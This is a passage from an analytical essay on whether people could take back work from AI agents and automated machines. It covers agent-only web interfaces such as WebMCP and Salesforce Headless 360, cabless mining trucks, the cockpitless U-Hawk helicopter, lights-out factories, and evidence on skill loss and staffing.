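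The user can often watch the result. In an example from VentureBeat's *Google Chrome ships WebMCP in early preview*, a shopper wants a dress for a cocktail party. The agent uses one tool to fetch the shop's dresses, picks out suitable ones, and uses another tool to make the page show only those. The shopper can then go on browsing by hand. But in an example Google gives in Chrome for Developers' *15 updates from Google I/O 2026* (2026), the agent queries a travel company's systems directly and presents a finished itinerary for approval, so the traveller doesn't watch it fill in forms.

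Walderman and colleagues also suggest that a site might hide the form meant for people when the user works mainly through an agent, to leave more room to show the stamps. For long jobs, they expect developers to temporarily disable or remove the form and show that an agent is in control. Someone who wanted to step in would first need a way to get the form back.

Even a visible form can break unnoticed. The "add-stamp" tool calls addStamp without going through the form, so if an update broke the form's year field, agents would go on adding stamps and only people would run into the fault. An agent that clicked and typed its way through the form would run into it too, and the owner would soon find out. Computer-using agents therefore test the human screen every time they use it, but that testing stops when they use WebMCP tools instead, even though the tools and the form share code.

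WebMCP's designers intend it to be used with a person present. Community notes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, exclude fully autonomous agents and browsers running without a visible window from its scope. Chrome for Developers (2026) is less strict, saying that tools may work without a window but that Google designed them mainly for use with a person involved. WebMCP doesn't enforce this. In August 2026, Dominic Farolino of Google told W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposals for the web, that WebMCP can't verify whether a person is driving the browser. He said this was up to the makers of each product, according to the minutes in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026).

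WebMCP is still experimental. In June 2026 Google opened an origin trial, a time-limited programme that lets websites use an unfinished browser feature with real visitors (Chrome for Developers, 2026). *Intent to Experiment*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, lists Chrome versions 149 to 156 as the planned trial period and estimates that WebMCP will ship in version 157. Microsoft's *WebMCP*, the sign-up page for a parallel trial in its Edge browser, gives 17 November 2026 as the end date. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has shown interest and asked for changes, while the team behind WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari, opposes the proposal.

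TAG was still reviewing WebMCP on 26 October 2026, when it published concerns that it wanted the designers to address before release. One was that sites could describe their functions in a form that only agents can access. This might lead to a "web for agents", with sites that people can no longer use in the ordinary way. People might also have to ask an agent which tools a site offers. TAG's members disagreed about how serious each concern was, and they also saw value in the proposal.

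Early use of WebMCP partly supports the worry about agent-only functions. Farolino reported that developers had registered tools written in code about 172 million times during the Chrome trial, compared with about 20,000 registrations of tools made from labelled forms. People can always fill in a labelled form themselves, whereas a tool written in code can run any function, even one that has no button on the page.

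Many of the coded tools probably have matching buttons. The Chromium team hopes that most will be thin wrappers around code that already runs the site. Yoav Weiss, who is deploying WebMCP on Shopify's online shops, told TAG that the shops' tools search the catalogue, show versions of a product, manage orders and look up shop policies, all of which shoppers can usually do by hand. But developers could stop building the buttons without changing the tools.

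### Salesforce and the separate entrance

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep customer records and handle sales and support. In April 2026 it announced Headless 360 ("headless" means without a screen), quoting its co-founder Parker Harris: "Why should you ever log into Salesforce again?" For 25 years, the company said, a support worker had opened a console, clicked into a customer's case and updated it by hand. With Headless 360, an agent can do the same work through an API, an MCP tool or a typed command, without opening a browser.

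Salesforce promises in its headline that agents can call "everything on Salesforce", but narrows this in the text below to "the capabilities your agents need most". These include the steps for resolving support cases and closing sales, and the customer data in its Data 360 product. The release also added more than 60 MCP tools and more than 30 sets of instructions for coding agents, which let them work directly with a company's data, workflows and business rules. If the narrower description is accurate, people may still need a screen to use some functions.

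The screens remain for now. Salesforce says people and agents work in its Customer 360 apps, which sales and support staff use, in Slack, its workplace chat program, and in Headless 360. Agents work under the same approval chains, business rules and permissions as employees. This would help people take work back from agents, because a support worker who reopened a case that an agent had half finished would find the same record under the same rules. Lù and colleagues warn that on other systems a direct connection may let an agent skip the password prompts and two-factor checks that people go through.

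The larger change may be in what employees see. Salesforce wants conversations to become the main interface, and it has built a service that shows small interactive cards inside Slack, ChatGPT and other programs. A manager might get a card for approving a refund, and a traveller might get one for rebooking a flight. A card is enough for making one decision, but it doesn't show the whole case or let the manager do the work that led up to it. If employees worked only with cards for years, the company could drop the old console without much complaint, and few people would notice the loss until the agents failed.

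### Functions with no screen

Salesforce, WebMCP and VOIX have not entirely removed the screen for human users. Services without such a screen existed before AI agents. When a shopper pays online, for example, the shop's software checks the card through an API, and clerks have no form for doing this. People lose little control as a result, because clerks never had that job.

A bigger risk is that an old program keeps its screen but gains new functions that only agents can use. Suppose an insurer's claims program has a form for every kind of claim. In 2028 the insurer starts to cover damage to home robots, and its developers write commands for agents to process these claims but no form for clerks, because agents already handle nearly all the other claims. Every old form would still work, and a survey that counted programs with screens would show no change. But if a fifth of claims eventually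 involved robots, clerks could process only the other four fifths.

However, lost screens may be easier to replace than lost truck cabs. An MCP or WebMCP tool comes with a list of its inputs and their types, and software can turn that list into a simple form without AI. A company that had to switch off its agents might be able to give clerks a rough screen within days or weeks. The screen would show which fields to fill in, but not which command to run next or when to refuse a claim. Clerks could look that up if it was written in the agents' instructions, but not if the agents had learned it in training.

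The available counts are a poor guide to how many services offer agent interfaces. In the Chrome trial, a page registers its tools each time somebody opens it, so one busy shop could account for millions of the 172 million registrations. Salesforce says its marketplace offers more than 1,000 agents, tools and MCP servers, compared with 10,000 Salesforce apps and 2,600 Slack apps. That suggests agent products are still a minority there, but the 1,000 includes both agents and the interfaces they use.

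### Accessibility markup

Developers can label the parts of a web page, using HTML and an extension called ARIA, so that other software can identify a search field, for example, or a button that opens a menu. Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, depend on these labels, and some agents use them too. A shop that wants agents to find its checkout button therefore has a commercial reason to label it properly, which also helps its blind customers.

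hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes the WebKit team's argument that if agents find a page hard to use, the labels need fixing, because better labels help everyone. The team adds that separate tools would be less reliable than their supporters hope, since an agent still has to choose a tool by its description, which may be inaccurate. Some TAG members worry that WebMCP removes the incentive to make pages accessible, and they want the designers to finish the version based on labelled forms before shipping the one based on code.

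Farolino replied that labels are not enough. He pointed out that Apple's own assistant, Siri, operates Mac apps through special commands much like WebMCP's, even though those apps are known for being accessible. He also cited developers who had found commands cheaper and more accurate than clicking. Weiss doubted that anyone could define labels in advance for everything that shops and other sites do. The group that develops WebMCP treats better labels as a separate, complementary problem. It resolved to request an accessibility review in August 2026, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026).

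The dispute matters because agents that depend on good labels give site owners a reason to maintain the page people use, while agents with their own commands do not. That incentive is already imperfect. Matthew Atkinson, a TAG member, told the group that some developers fill ARIA labels with text meant for agents. A blind visitor's screen reader might read aloud instructions that make no sense to a person.

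WebMCP could also help disabled people. Someone who can't use a website's pop-up calendar could tell an agent the date and let it make the booking. But if the agent stopped working, that person would be left with the same calendar, which the site's owner might have had less reason to fix while agents could make the bookings.

### Sites that refuse agents

Some site owners block agents altogether. One reason, according to Lù and colleagues, is that frequent visits by automated browsers can strain a site's servers and slow it down for people. Owners block them with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs. As agents improve, owners make the puzzles harder. Some people can no longer solve them, so even a page kept for human visitors can become less usable for people.

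Lù and colleagues suggest limiting how many agents can use a site at once and making the others wait. A site could tell users from agents by asking for a fingerprint or a passkey (a login stored on the user's device). Owners could then admit agents without slowing the page or making visitors solve puzzles.

Site owners also want control over what agents do on their sites. Schultze and colleagues complain that an outside agent ignores the steps a site's developers designed and decides for itself how to use the page. With VOIX or WebMCP, the owner writes the list of permitted actions. A shop that blocks clicking agents today might welcome agents that keep to its own commands, in which case its block would keep work on the human page only until those commands were ready. A site funded by advertising has a more lasting reason to keep human visitors, because its advertisements are meant for people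 and won't lead an agent to buy anything.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 in a case about how far a site's owner can go in refusing agents. It accused Comet's shopping agent of working inside customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI. Perplexity argues that the agent acts for the customer and so has the customer's permission. If Amazon finally wins, it can require customers to shop through pages made for people, or through an agent of its choosing, for as long as it wants. If Perplexity wins, owners who can't keep agents out will have a stronger reason to write commands for them.

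## Trucks, aircraft and factories built without a place for people

A mining truck has to carry its cab on every trip, and a helicopter its cockpit, even when nobody is in it. An insurer can keep an unused claims form at almost no cost. Owners of trucks and aircraft therefore have more reason than most software owners to remove human controls, which makes these machines a hard test of the argument's second step, that reuse stays cheaper than rebuilding.

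### Komatsu's thousand trucks

Komatsu's fleet is the best evidence that automated trucks keep their cabs. In April 2026 Komatsu put its 1,000th autonomous "ultra-class" truck, the largest size, into service at Nevada Gold Mines. Komatsu (2026) reports that more than 500 of these trucks are 930Es, a model whose newest version carries 290 tonnes, and that customers have moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes with its system since 2008. The fleet has grown quickly from nearly 400 trucks in 2021, according to Mining Magazine's *Komatsu chasing sustainability at Minexpo*.

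Komatsu's announcement doesn't mention cabs, but nearly all of the thousand trucks probably have one. In 2016 Trade Trucks described the autonomous 930E and 830E as regular trucks fitted with navigation systems. Mining Connection's *Komatsu's Autonomous Haulage Systems Truck to Hit the Market Soon* reported that the autonomous models then in use had cabs, although nobody drove them. Komatsu has kept adding 930Es since then, and in 2021 it still had no cabless truck to sell. The emergency buttons inside its autonomous trucks also suggest that people still climb aboard.

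One reason to keep the cab is that most of Komatsu's customers still employ drivers. Only about 3% of the world's mining trucks run autonomously, according to Mining Magazine's *Komatsu turns to Silicon Valley to accelerate automation*. Komatsu and Applied Intuition, a vehicle-software company, are developing a common platform that will cover everything from aids for human drivers to full autonomy. Selling the same truck to mines with and without drivers spreads the cost of designing it. That reason would disappear if most mines went driverless, because only a minority of buyers would need the cab.

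In September 2016, at the MINExpo trade show in Las Vegas, Komatsu unveiled an autonomous haul truck with no cab. It could carry 230 tonnes at about 40 miles per hour (64 km/h) and drive equally well in both directions. According to *Komatsu launches innovative autonomous haulage vehicle at MINExpo 2016* (2016), the company planned to bring it to market "in the near future". Five years later, Mining Magazine reported that the truck had never left the concept stage. A spokeswoman said Komatsu was still working on a commercially viable cabless truck but now also wanted its future designs to produce no emissions. She did not say why the 2016 design was not viable.

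Meanwhile, Komatsu's rival Caterpillar won customers by offering to retrofit trucks that mines already owned. Komatsu's customers had needed to buy new trucks, but by the 2021 show Komatsu was also promoting retrofits. In those years, as the second step predicts, buyers paid to reuse their trucks, while the redesigned truck was only exhibited at the trade show.

A retrofit can still change the mine around the truck. At Freeport-McMoRan's Bagdad copper mine in Arizona, 33 converted trucks have run without drivers since August 2025, according to the trade writer Rollins. Freeport built a command centre, upgraded its communications, widened the roads and kept seven driver-operated trucks in a separate area. These changes wouldn't stop a person from driving a converted truck, and wider roads might help. The company says 217 of its drivers had moved to other jobs by mid-September 2025, some operating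 shovels or supporting the autonomous system. If they are still at Bagdad, it may be one of the easier mines to return to human drivers, at least until their driving skills fade.

### What a truck gains by losing its cab

Chinese mines have gone further than Komatsu's customers. At Yimin, an open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia, 100 battery-electric trucks without cabs started work in 2025. The mine's owner, the energy company China Huaneng, developed them with partners including the truck maker XCMG and Huawei, which provides the driving software. Huawei's *World's First Fleet of 100 5G-A Autonomous Electric Mining Trucks* reports that each truck carries 90 tonnes at up to 50 km/h and works in temperatures as low as −40°C. Before then, four teams of drivers worked in shifts around the clock, and transport accounted for half of the mine's safety incidents.

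A driverless truck keeps drivers out of danger whether or not it has a cab, so safety is a better explanation for Huaneng automating the trucks than for it removing the cabs. Huawei, however, presents the missing cab as proof that the mine puts safety first.

International Mining's *SANY opens up on SKT145Ei cabless, autonomous & battery mining truck* (2026) summarises a video in which Zhang Long, from SANY's mining team, gives reasons for the truck's cabless design. He says that engineers who retrofit an ordinary truck have to work around its original structure, so they can't always put sensors and controllers in the best places. SANY designed the SKT145Ei together with its driving system from the start. Its sensors are cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

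Removing the cab from a truck also removes the seat, windows, heater, steps and a frame strong enough to protect a driver from falling rock. This makes the truck shorter, which helps on narrow haul roads. Engineers can then place the sensors for the best view of the road and the controllers where a mechanic can easily reach them. There is also no cab to clean, heat or repair.

A truck with no driver doesn't need a front. An ordinary truck usually has to turn round near the excavator and reverse into position, so that it can drive away forwards once loaded. It turns and reverses again at the dump. EACON says its AT150, which carries 136 tonnes, can arrive at either place with one end leading and leave with the other. Both ends have sensors to detect road edges, obstacles and other vehicles, and all the wheels steer. EACON developed the truck with the Chinese manufacturer NHL and the energy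 company SPIC, and it now works at an SPIC mine in northern China.

This saves a larger share of time on shorter trips. Suppose turning and reversing take 30 seconds at each end. On a 20-minute round trip, a truck that skips both saves a minute, or 5%, so 95 such trucks could do the work of 100. On a 40-minute trip the saving is only 2.5%. The advantage is greatest at small or crowded mines, where trucks spend more of their time manoeuvring.

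Komatsu's 2016 concept was also meant to spread the weight equally over four wheels, whether the truck was full or empty. Mining Connection reported that this would improve handling, reduce tyre wear and increase the load the truck could carry.

The claims about these benefits all come from companies that sell the trucks, and their announcements don't include a figure for how much money the missing cab saves. SANY's sales could directly test the second step. In June 2026 it shipped 50 autonomous SKT145E trucks to mines in Inner Mongolia, according to International Mining's *SANY ships 50 autonomous battery SKT145E trucks to Inner Mongolia* (2026). The SKT145Ei is the cabless version of the same truck, so the 50 presumably have cabs. If mines could buy either version and most chose the cabless one, that would count strongly against the second step.

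The switch to electric trucks may speed up the loss of cabs. A mine that replaces its diesel trucks has to buy new ones anyway, so under the break-even rule a truck without a cab may cost nothing extra. The cabless trucks at Yimin and those from SANY and EACON are all battery-electric. Huawei cites a forecast that Chinese mines would buy more than 2,000 electric trucks in 2025.

### Roads that suit only the new trucks

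Cabless trucks can also change a mine in ways that keep ordinary trucks out. A mine can leave out the turning areas beside the excavators if none of its trucks need to turn round. If the trucks are shorter and easier to steer, the mine can have tighter bends and perhaps narrower ramps. Narrower ramps would save digging, because a wide ramp in a deep pit forces the mine to remove more waste rock.

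Suppose a mine used AT150s for ten years and dug all its new ramps and loading areas to suit them. If it then lost trust in the driving software, it couldn't just hire drivers and rent ordinary trucks, because they would have no room to turn. It would first have to widen the pit, which could take months. A pit planned for cabless trucks from the beginning could be in this position, but Yimin probably isn't, since drivers worked there before the new trucks arrived and its roads presumably still suit ordinary vehicles.

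At Yimin, a central service also plans the trucks' routes and decides where each will dump its load. When one truck parks, the others receive its position. Machines change the trucks' batteries in under six minutes. EACON's software also uses charge levels and charger availability to assign work. People who took over at either mine would have to dispatch the trucks as well as drive them. Mines with drivers already employ dispatchers, who could coordinate the trucks by radio, though the trucks would probably wait more.

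### Taking over from outside

SANY's truck has no cab but can still have a human interface, because people can take it over on site or from a distance. The announcement from SANY doesn't describe the equipment for this. On-site takeover probably means that someone standing nearby steers with a handset. Remote takeover is likely to use a screen and driving controls in a control room, as in the XCMG truck that Equipment World described. How far these satisfy the six conditions for human operation depends on where the person is:

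| Condition | Person beside the truck | Person in a control room |
|---|---|---|
| Access | met, if it is safe to approach | met while the network works |
| Fit | probably met for short, slow moves | met if the controls are like a truck's |
| Legibility | sees the truck and ground directly, but not the far side | depends on the cameras |
| Permission | depends on who may switch modes | depends on who may switch modes |
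| Staffing | depends on the mine | depends on the mine |
| Pace | fails for regular haulage | possible, but SANY gives no figures |

The takeover feature can therefore meet the conditions of access and fit on its own. It also meets half of the permission condition, because the truck's software lets a person take control. The employer has to provide the rest, including enough trained people.

On-site takeover is most useful for moving a truck that has stopped in a bad place. An operator standing nearby can see the ground and doesn't need the mine's long-distance network, although the handset still needs a connection to the truck. It doesn't suit a 20-minute trip, because someone on foot could not keep up and walking beside a loaded truck would be dangerous.

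People taking over the trucks remotely could keep some rock moving, but only if the network could carry enough video. Yimin's 5G network sends data from the trucks at 500 megabits per second, with a delay of 20 milliseconds. A truck at 50 km/h travels about 28 centimetres in that time, so the network's delay alone shouldn't make remote driving impractical, though the cameras and screens add more delay. Capacity may be a bigger problem. If each remote driver needed 20 megabits per second of video and all the trucks shared the 500 megabits, the network could support only 25 drivers at once, a quarter of the fleet. The limit could be higher if several transmitters covered the mine and each had that capacity.

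If the mine's network failed or came under attack, a cab would still be useful if the truck let a driver steer without the network. Applied Intuition is designing its system for Komatsu so that trucks can keep working when the network drops. This would protect production but make the trucks depend even more on their onboard AI.

Zhang Long describes the new jobs as fleet management, monitoring, dispatching and remote control, with each person looking after many trucks instead of one. A person driving remotely could not look after that many, because they can steer only one truck at a time.

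### How many trucks have no cab

Sources that count autonomous haul trucks don't count those without cabs separately, so the share without cabs can only be estimated roughly. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) tracked 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, of which 3,843 were in China. The total includes autonomy-ready trucks, which may still have drivers.

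The 100 trucks at Yimin are 1.8% of that total. The AT150s, SKT145Eis and other cabless models would add to this, but their makers' announcements don't include the number at work. International Mining reports that one of its editors saw a smaller cabless truck, the EQ100E from EACON and the manufacturer Tonly, on trial at a coal mine in Xinjiang in July 2026, and had also seen cabless versions of heavier trucks in Chinese test programmes. Even 300 cabless trucks in all would be only about 5% of the total. A reasonable guess is that 2% to 5% of autonomous haul trucks have no cab. If only 3% of all mining trucks are autonomous, roughly one mining truck in a thousand has no cab.

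The total is uncertain as well. Zhang, a reporter for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, quotes an official of China's coal association who expected the country to have more than 10,000 driverless mining trucks by 2026 or 2027, far more than GlobalData has found so far. Zhang also reports that EACON had over 2,300 running in December 2025 and more than half of the Chinese market, which implies fewer than 4,600 in the country then. If China now had 10,000, the Yimin fleet would be less than 1% of the world's autonomous trucks.

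The cabless share could rise quickly because the fleet is growing fast. GlobalData counted 562 autonomous trucks in China in July 2024 and 2,090 a year later, according to Mining Technology, and the count rose by about 1,750 in the year to July 2026. If China kept adding trucks at that rate and half of the new ones were cabless, about a quarter of the world's autonomous trucks would lack cabs after three years, assuming that fleets elsewhere stayed the same size and no existing trucks were replaced. The future share therefore depends much less on today's small share than on the choices Chinese mines make over the next few years.

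### The Black Hawk loses its cockpit

A mine that wants cabless trucks has to buy new ones, but an old helicopter can be converted by removing the cockpit. Sikorsky, the Lockheed Martin subsidiary that makes the Black Hawk military helicopter, has done such a conversion after years of work on versions that kept the cockpit.

Sikorsky began by adding MATRIX, its autonomous flight software, to a Black Hawk that pilots could still fly. DARPA supported this work through a programme to reduce aircrews' workload. In 2022 an autonomous Black Hawk flew for 30 minutes with nobody on board, according to Fox Business' *Army to test first-ever pilot optional Black Hawk helicopter*. The US Army received a similar aircraft, the UH-60MX, in March 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Completes Integration of MATRIX Autonomy Suite* (2026) reports that it can fly with a crew, with an optional pilot, or fully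 autonomously. Its flight controls are fly-by-wire, which means computers pass on the pilot's commands electronically.

The UH-60MX fits well with the argument for preserving human interfaces, because it can do its job without people and a trained pilot can still climb in and take over. Another such helicopter, which can also carry a pilot, is in testing. Ryan (2026), in *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance*, reports that its flights in Tennessee included autonomous landings and mission changes directed remotely.

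But Sikorsky's experience with the optionally piloted Black Hawk also led it to remove the cockpit. TWZ's *UH-60 Black Hawk Cargo Drone With Clamshell Nose Breaks Cover* quotes Rich Benton, who runs the company, as asking "why couldn't we just take the cockpit out of that". Sikorsky bought a used Army UH-60L in early 2025, took about ten months to turn it into the U-Hawk, and unveiled it that October. The company replaced the nose with two sideways-opening doors and a loading ramp, and removed the pilots' and crew chiefs' stations.

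Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Converts BLACK HAWK® into U-Hawk™, A Battle-Ready Autonomous UAS* (2025) says the conversion gives the aircraft 25% more cargo space. It could carry up to four standard military containers instead of two, a pod of six rockets, or a small ground vehicle that drives off down the ramp. The gain is mostly in room and easier loading, because the maximum payload of 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kg) is roughly the same as that of a UH-60L with a crew. Some missiles and vehicles are too long for an ordinary Black Hawk's cabin, so the crew has to hang them underneath, which shortens the helicopter's range.

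Sikorsky also saves money because the aircraft no longer has to meet standards for carrying people. Igor Cherepinsky, its head of innovation, told TWZ that the U-Hawk's flight computers cost tens of thousands of dollars, compared with hundreds of thousands on an aircraft built to carry people. SANY and EACON don't claim a similar saving for their trucks. Dropping the standards also makes the U-Hawk's conversion harder to undo, since putting pilots back would require a new nose, new controls and probably new computers.

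A person on the ground directs the U-Hawk with a tablet. Sikorsky says people with no aviation background can quickly learn to do this. That would make staffing easier, since training a helicopter pilot takes far longer. Sikorsky says these users could also operate the aircraft like a crane to move loads around a field. A central command post could set speeds and altitudes in more detail. But the tablet only lets its user give instructions to MATRIX, which plans the flight and controls the aircraft.

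Whether people could operate the U-Hawk without AI depends on how much of MATRIX counts as AI. Ordinary automatic controllers can keep a helicopter steady, but recognising a safe landing place from camera images is closer to what people mean by AI. If the Army stopped trusting the image recognition, an operator might still be able to fly the aircraft between points chosen in advance, if the software allowed it. A pilot aboard a UH-60MX could instead land by looking out of the window.

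The U-Hawk had not flown by mid-October 2026. In November 2025 Sikorsky had expected flight tests by mid-2026, production by the end of that year and deliveries in 2027. The Vanguard USA's *Sikorsky's cockpitless U-Hawk enters flight test program* reports that a company official promised in October 2026 that the first flight would come later in the year. Defense Daily's *Sikorsky's Unmanned U-Hawk Enters Flight Test Program, Sees 'More Interest' From Marines* reports that Benton said the aircraft had entered a flight test programme and that the Marines were interested. The Vanguard USA adds that no customer had publicly announced a contract, and that the Army's money for autonomous Black Hawks had so far gone to the UH-60MX.

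The evidence from the Black Hawk is mixed. The Army has paid for the version with a cockpit, while Sikorsky funded the prototype without one itself. The Army also plans to fly Black Hawks until at least 2070, and many of those flights will carry soldiers, so most cockpits will probably stay for a long time. But existing helicopters could still lose their cockpits. Sikorsky wants to convert UH-60Ls that the Army is retiring, hundreds of which should become available in the coming years, and it is considering a conversion kit for Black Hawks in service. If it sells one, an owner could remove the controls from a working aircraft decades before replacing it. An estimate based on the lifetime of machines would miss such conversions.

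### A factory that runs in the dark

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controls, has run one of the best-known "lights-out" factories since around 2001. Robots there build other robots, and according to accounts from the early 2000s, the plant could run for up to 30 days without supervision, with the lights, heating and air conditioning off. Those accounts are old and depend largely on what FANUC said, so they are better evidence that such a factory is possible than of how it works today.

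The building lacks the comforts people need, but FANUC still has to let people in. The 30-day limit implies that someone enters between runs, and technicians have to be able to reach machines that break down. FANUC therefore has a reason to keep some doors, walkways and control panels, and it can turn on the lights for visits. It could probably make the hall fit for people again within a day or two, much faster than anyone could put a cab on an AT150. It would be harder to find workers who knew how to assemble a robot by hand, and the benches and tools they would need.

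A building's layout can be harder to reverse than a lack of lighting. Some warehouses save a great deal of space by storing goods in tightly packed stacks of bins with no aisles, and robots on rails above lift out the bins they need. If the robots stopped, a worker who wanted the bottom bin in a stack would have to lift off every bin above it, with nowhere to stand while doing so. Turning on the lights and hiring experienced warehouse staff would not be enough to get orders out.

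## Whether people could still use the controls that remain

If a warehouse kept its aisles and shelves, workers could reach every item when the robots stopped, but the warehouse would still need enough workers who knew the job. The third step of the argument, that people can use what owners keep, can therefore fail even where every cab, shelf and screen survives. Of the six conditions for human operation, staffing (having enough skilled workers), pace and permission are the most likely to fail in such a workplace.

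### Skills that nobody practises

When engineers automate a plant, they usually leave its operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that watching deprives operators of the practice they need to take over. An experienced operator moves the process smoothly to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the process swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. Taking over also demands more skill than normal operation, because something has already gone wrong.

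People also recall knowledge less well when they rarely use it, and Bainbridge doubted that they would remember classroom lessons without practice. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. She noted that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have time to do that.

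Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A company might therefore pass a test of manual operation soon after automating and fail it ten years later with the same equipment. Her paper draws on process plants and aircraft and contains few measurements, so it predicts that manual skills will decline but not how quickly.

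The most discussed recent measurement comes from four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks on a video screen for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The system was on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and still had the same screen and instruments.

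It is less clear that the AI caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The clinics were also busier, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that tired or hurried doctors might explain the result. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. This matters for taking work back, because a doctor can probably correct a habit much faster than relearn a skill.

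Two other results from the same clinics also call for caution. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy did not change. And with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below their unaided rate before it arrived. If the AI helps at all, something else, such as the heavier workload, may have lowered detection both with and without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the study a "contested first signal". The researchers who ran the study called it hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it.

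A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients at the start and 27.2% at the end. Given the size of the trial, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a moderate loss is still possible. The AI had not improved the experienced doctors' results either, so they may never have relied on it.

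An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a third study, which followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their performance on colonoscopies done without AI. The study covered a single centre, and its research team included developers of the AI system.

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of cause, though on simpler tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading problems, some of them with an AI assistant. After the researchers took the assistant away 10 to 15 minutes later, those who had used it did worse and gave up more often than those who never had it. But the participants were not experienced workers doing their own jobs, and the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts.

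None of these studies tests the case that matters for the third step, in which people stop doing a job altogether. The Polish doctors still worked without AI on some days, and even with it they guided the instrument themselves. A truck driver whose mine has automated may not drive a haul truck again for years. TinyFish's *competence has a carrying cost* cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 457 reports that comes closer. People who stopped practising lost half their gains in accuracy in about six and a half months, and half their gains in speed in about thirteen. If the losses continued at that pace, someone who stopped for two years would keep about 8% of the accuracy and 28% of the speed that training had added. Forgetting usually slows with time, and people who have done a job for decades probably keep more than that.

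### Drivers for 33 trucks

Freeport-McMoRan's Bagdad mine is a good place to count the people needed to take over from autonomous trucks, because it converted ordinary trucks that already had places for drivers. All 33 are in production, according to the company's *Bagdad Autonomous Haulage Passes 50-million-Ton Mark* (2026).

A week has 168 hours, so a truck that runs all week needs 4.2 drivers working 40 hours each, and the fleet would need about 139 drivers. If holidays, sickness and training took 15% of the drivers' time, the mine would need about 163, close to the 165 implied by Komatsu's ratio of five operators per truck. Trucks also stop for repairs, which would reduce the number somewhat.

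According to Freeport-McMoRan's *Bagdad Autonomous Haulage Fleet Conversion Fully Implemented* (2025), more than 200 people drove haul trucks at the Bagdad mine when the company announced the switch to autonomous trucks. The company promised that none of them would lose their jobs. Of the 217 it had placed in new roles by September 2025, about 80 were running shovels and other equipment at the mine, and 15 had retrained to work on the autonomous system. Most of the rest had moved to other departments.

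If the driving software failed tomorrow, the 95 people in the first two groups could keep about 22 of the 33 trucks running, before allowing for leave. But the trucks would then have little to carry, because many of those people now operate the shovels and other equipment that the trucks depend on. Bagdad would have to bring back drivers from other departments or hire new ones.

The training at Bagdad has also shifted toward working around the driverless trucks. Freeport-McMoRan's *Infrastructure Improvements Nearing Completion for Bagdad Autonomous Project* describes a simulator with wraparound screens, built from video and drone footage of the mine, where trainees practise driving a pickup truck among the autonomous trucks. This is sensible preparation for their current job, but a simulator that prepared them to take over would have to teach them to drive the haul trucks.

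### Work sized for machines

Even if there are enough skilled people, they may be unable to keep up if the owner has installed only as many controls as automated machines need. Rio Tinto, a mining company, runs 40 autonomous drills at its iron ore mines in Western Australia. The trade writer Pitts reports that one controller in an operations centre in Perth can plan the work of up to eight drills from a single console.

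At that ratio, five consoles are enough for all 40 drills. If Rio Tinto had to stop using the software that runs the drills, and the consoles also let a person steer a drill remotely, each controller could probably steer only one at a time. Five drills would then keep working, and hiring more operators would not help until the company had more consoles. Running all 40 drills around the clock would take 168 operators working 40 hours a week, compared with 21 to staff the five consoles.

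Automation can also lead customers and managers to expect more work. Pitts cites a company estimate that each of Rio Tinto's autonomous trucks ran about 700 hours more in 2018 than its ordinary trucks. If the company planned its railways and sales contracts around those extra hours, drivers who performed as well as before would still deliver less than the mine had promised.

In an office, the shortfall builds up. Suppose an insurer's agents settle 1,000 claims a day and its clerks could settle 400 through the same screen. After 30 days without the agents, 18,000 claims would be waiting. The clerks could reduce the harm by settling the most urgent claims first, but they would need a way to sort them, and the insurer might have left sorting to the agents too. Whether the backlog was acceptable would depend on how many customers could wait.

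People can't solve the problem of pace by checking the AI's decisions as it works. Bainbridge pointed out that companies install a computer because it can decide faster and weigh more factors than a person, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is following its rules. She concluded that if people had to check the details, the computer would have to work at a speed and by a method they could follow, even if that was less efficient. An owner who accepted this would lose some of the benefit of automating.

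### People without permission

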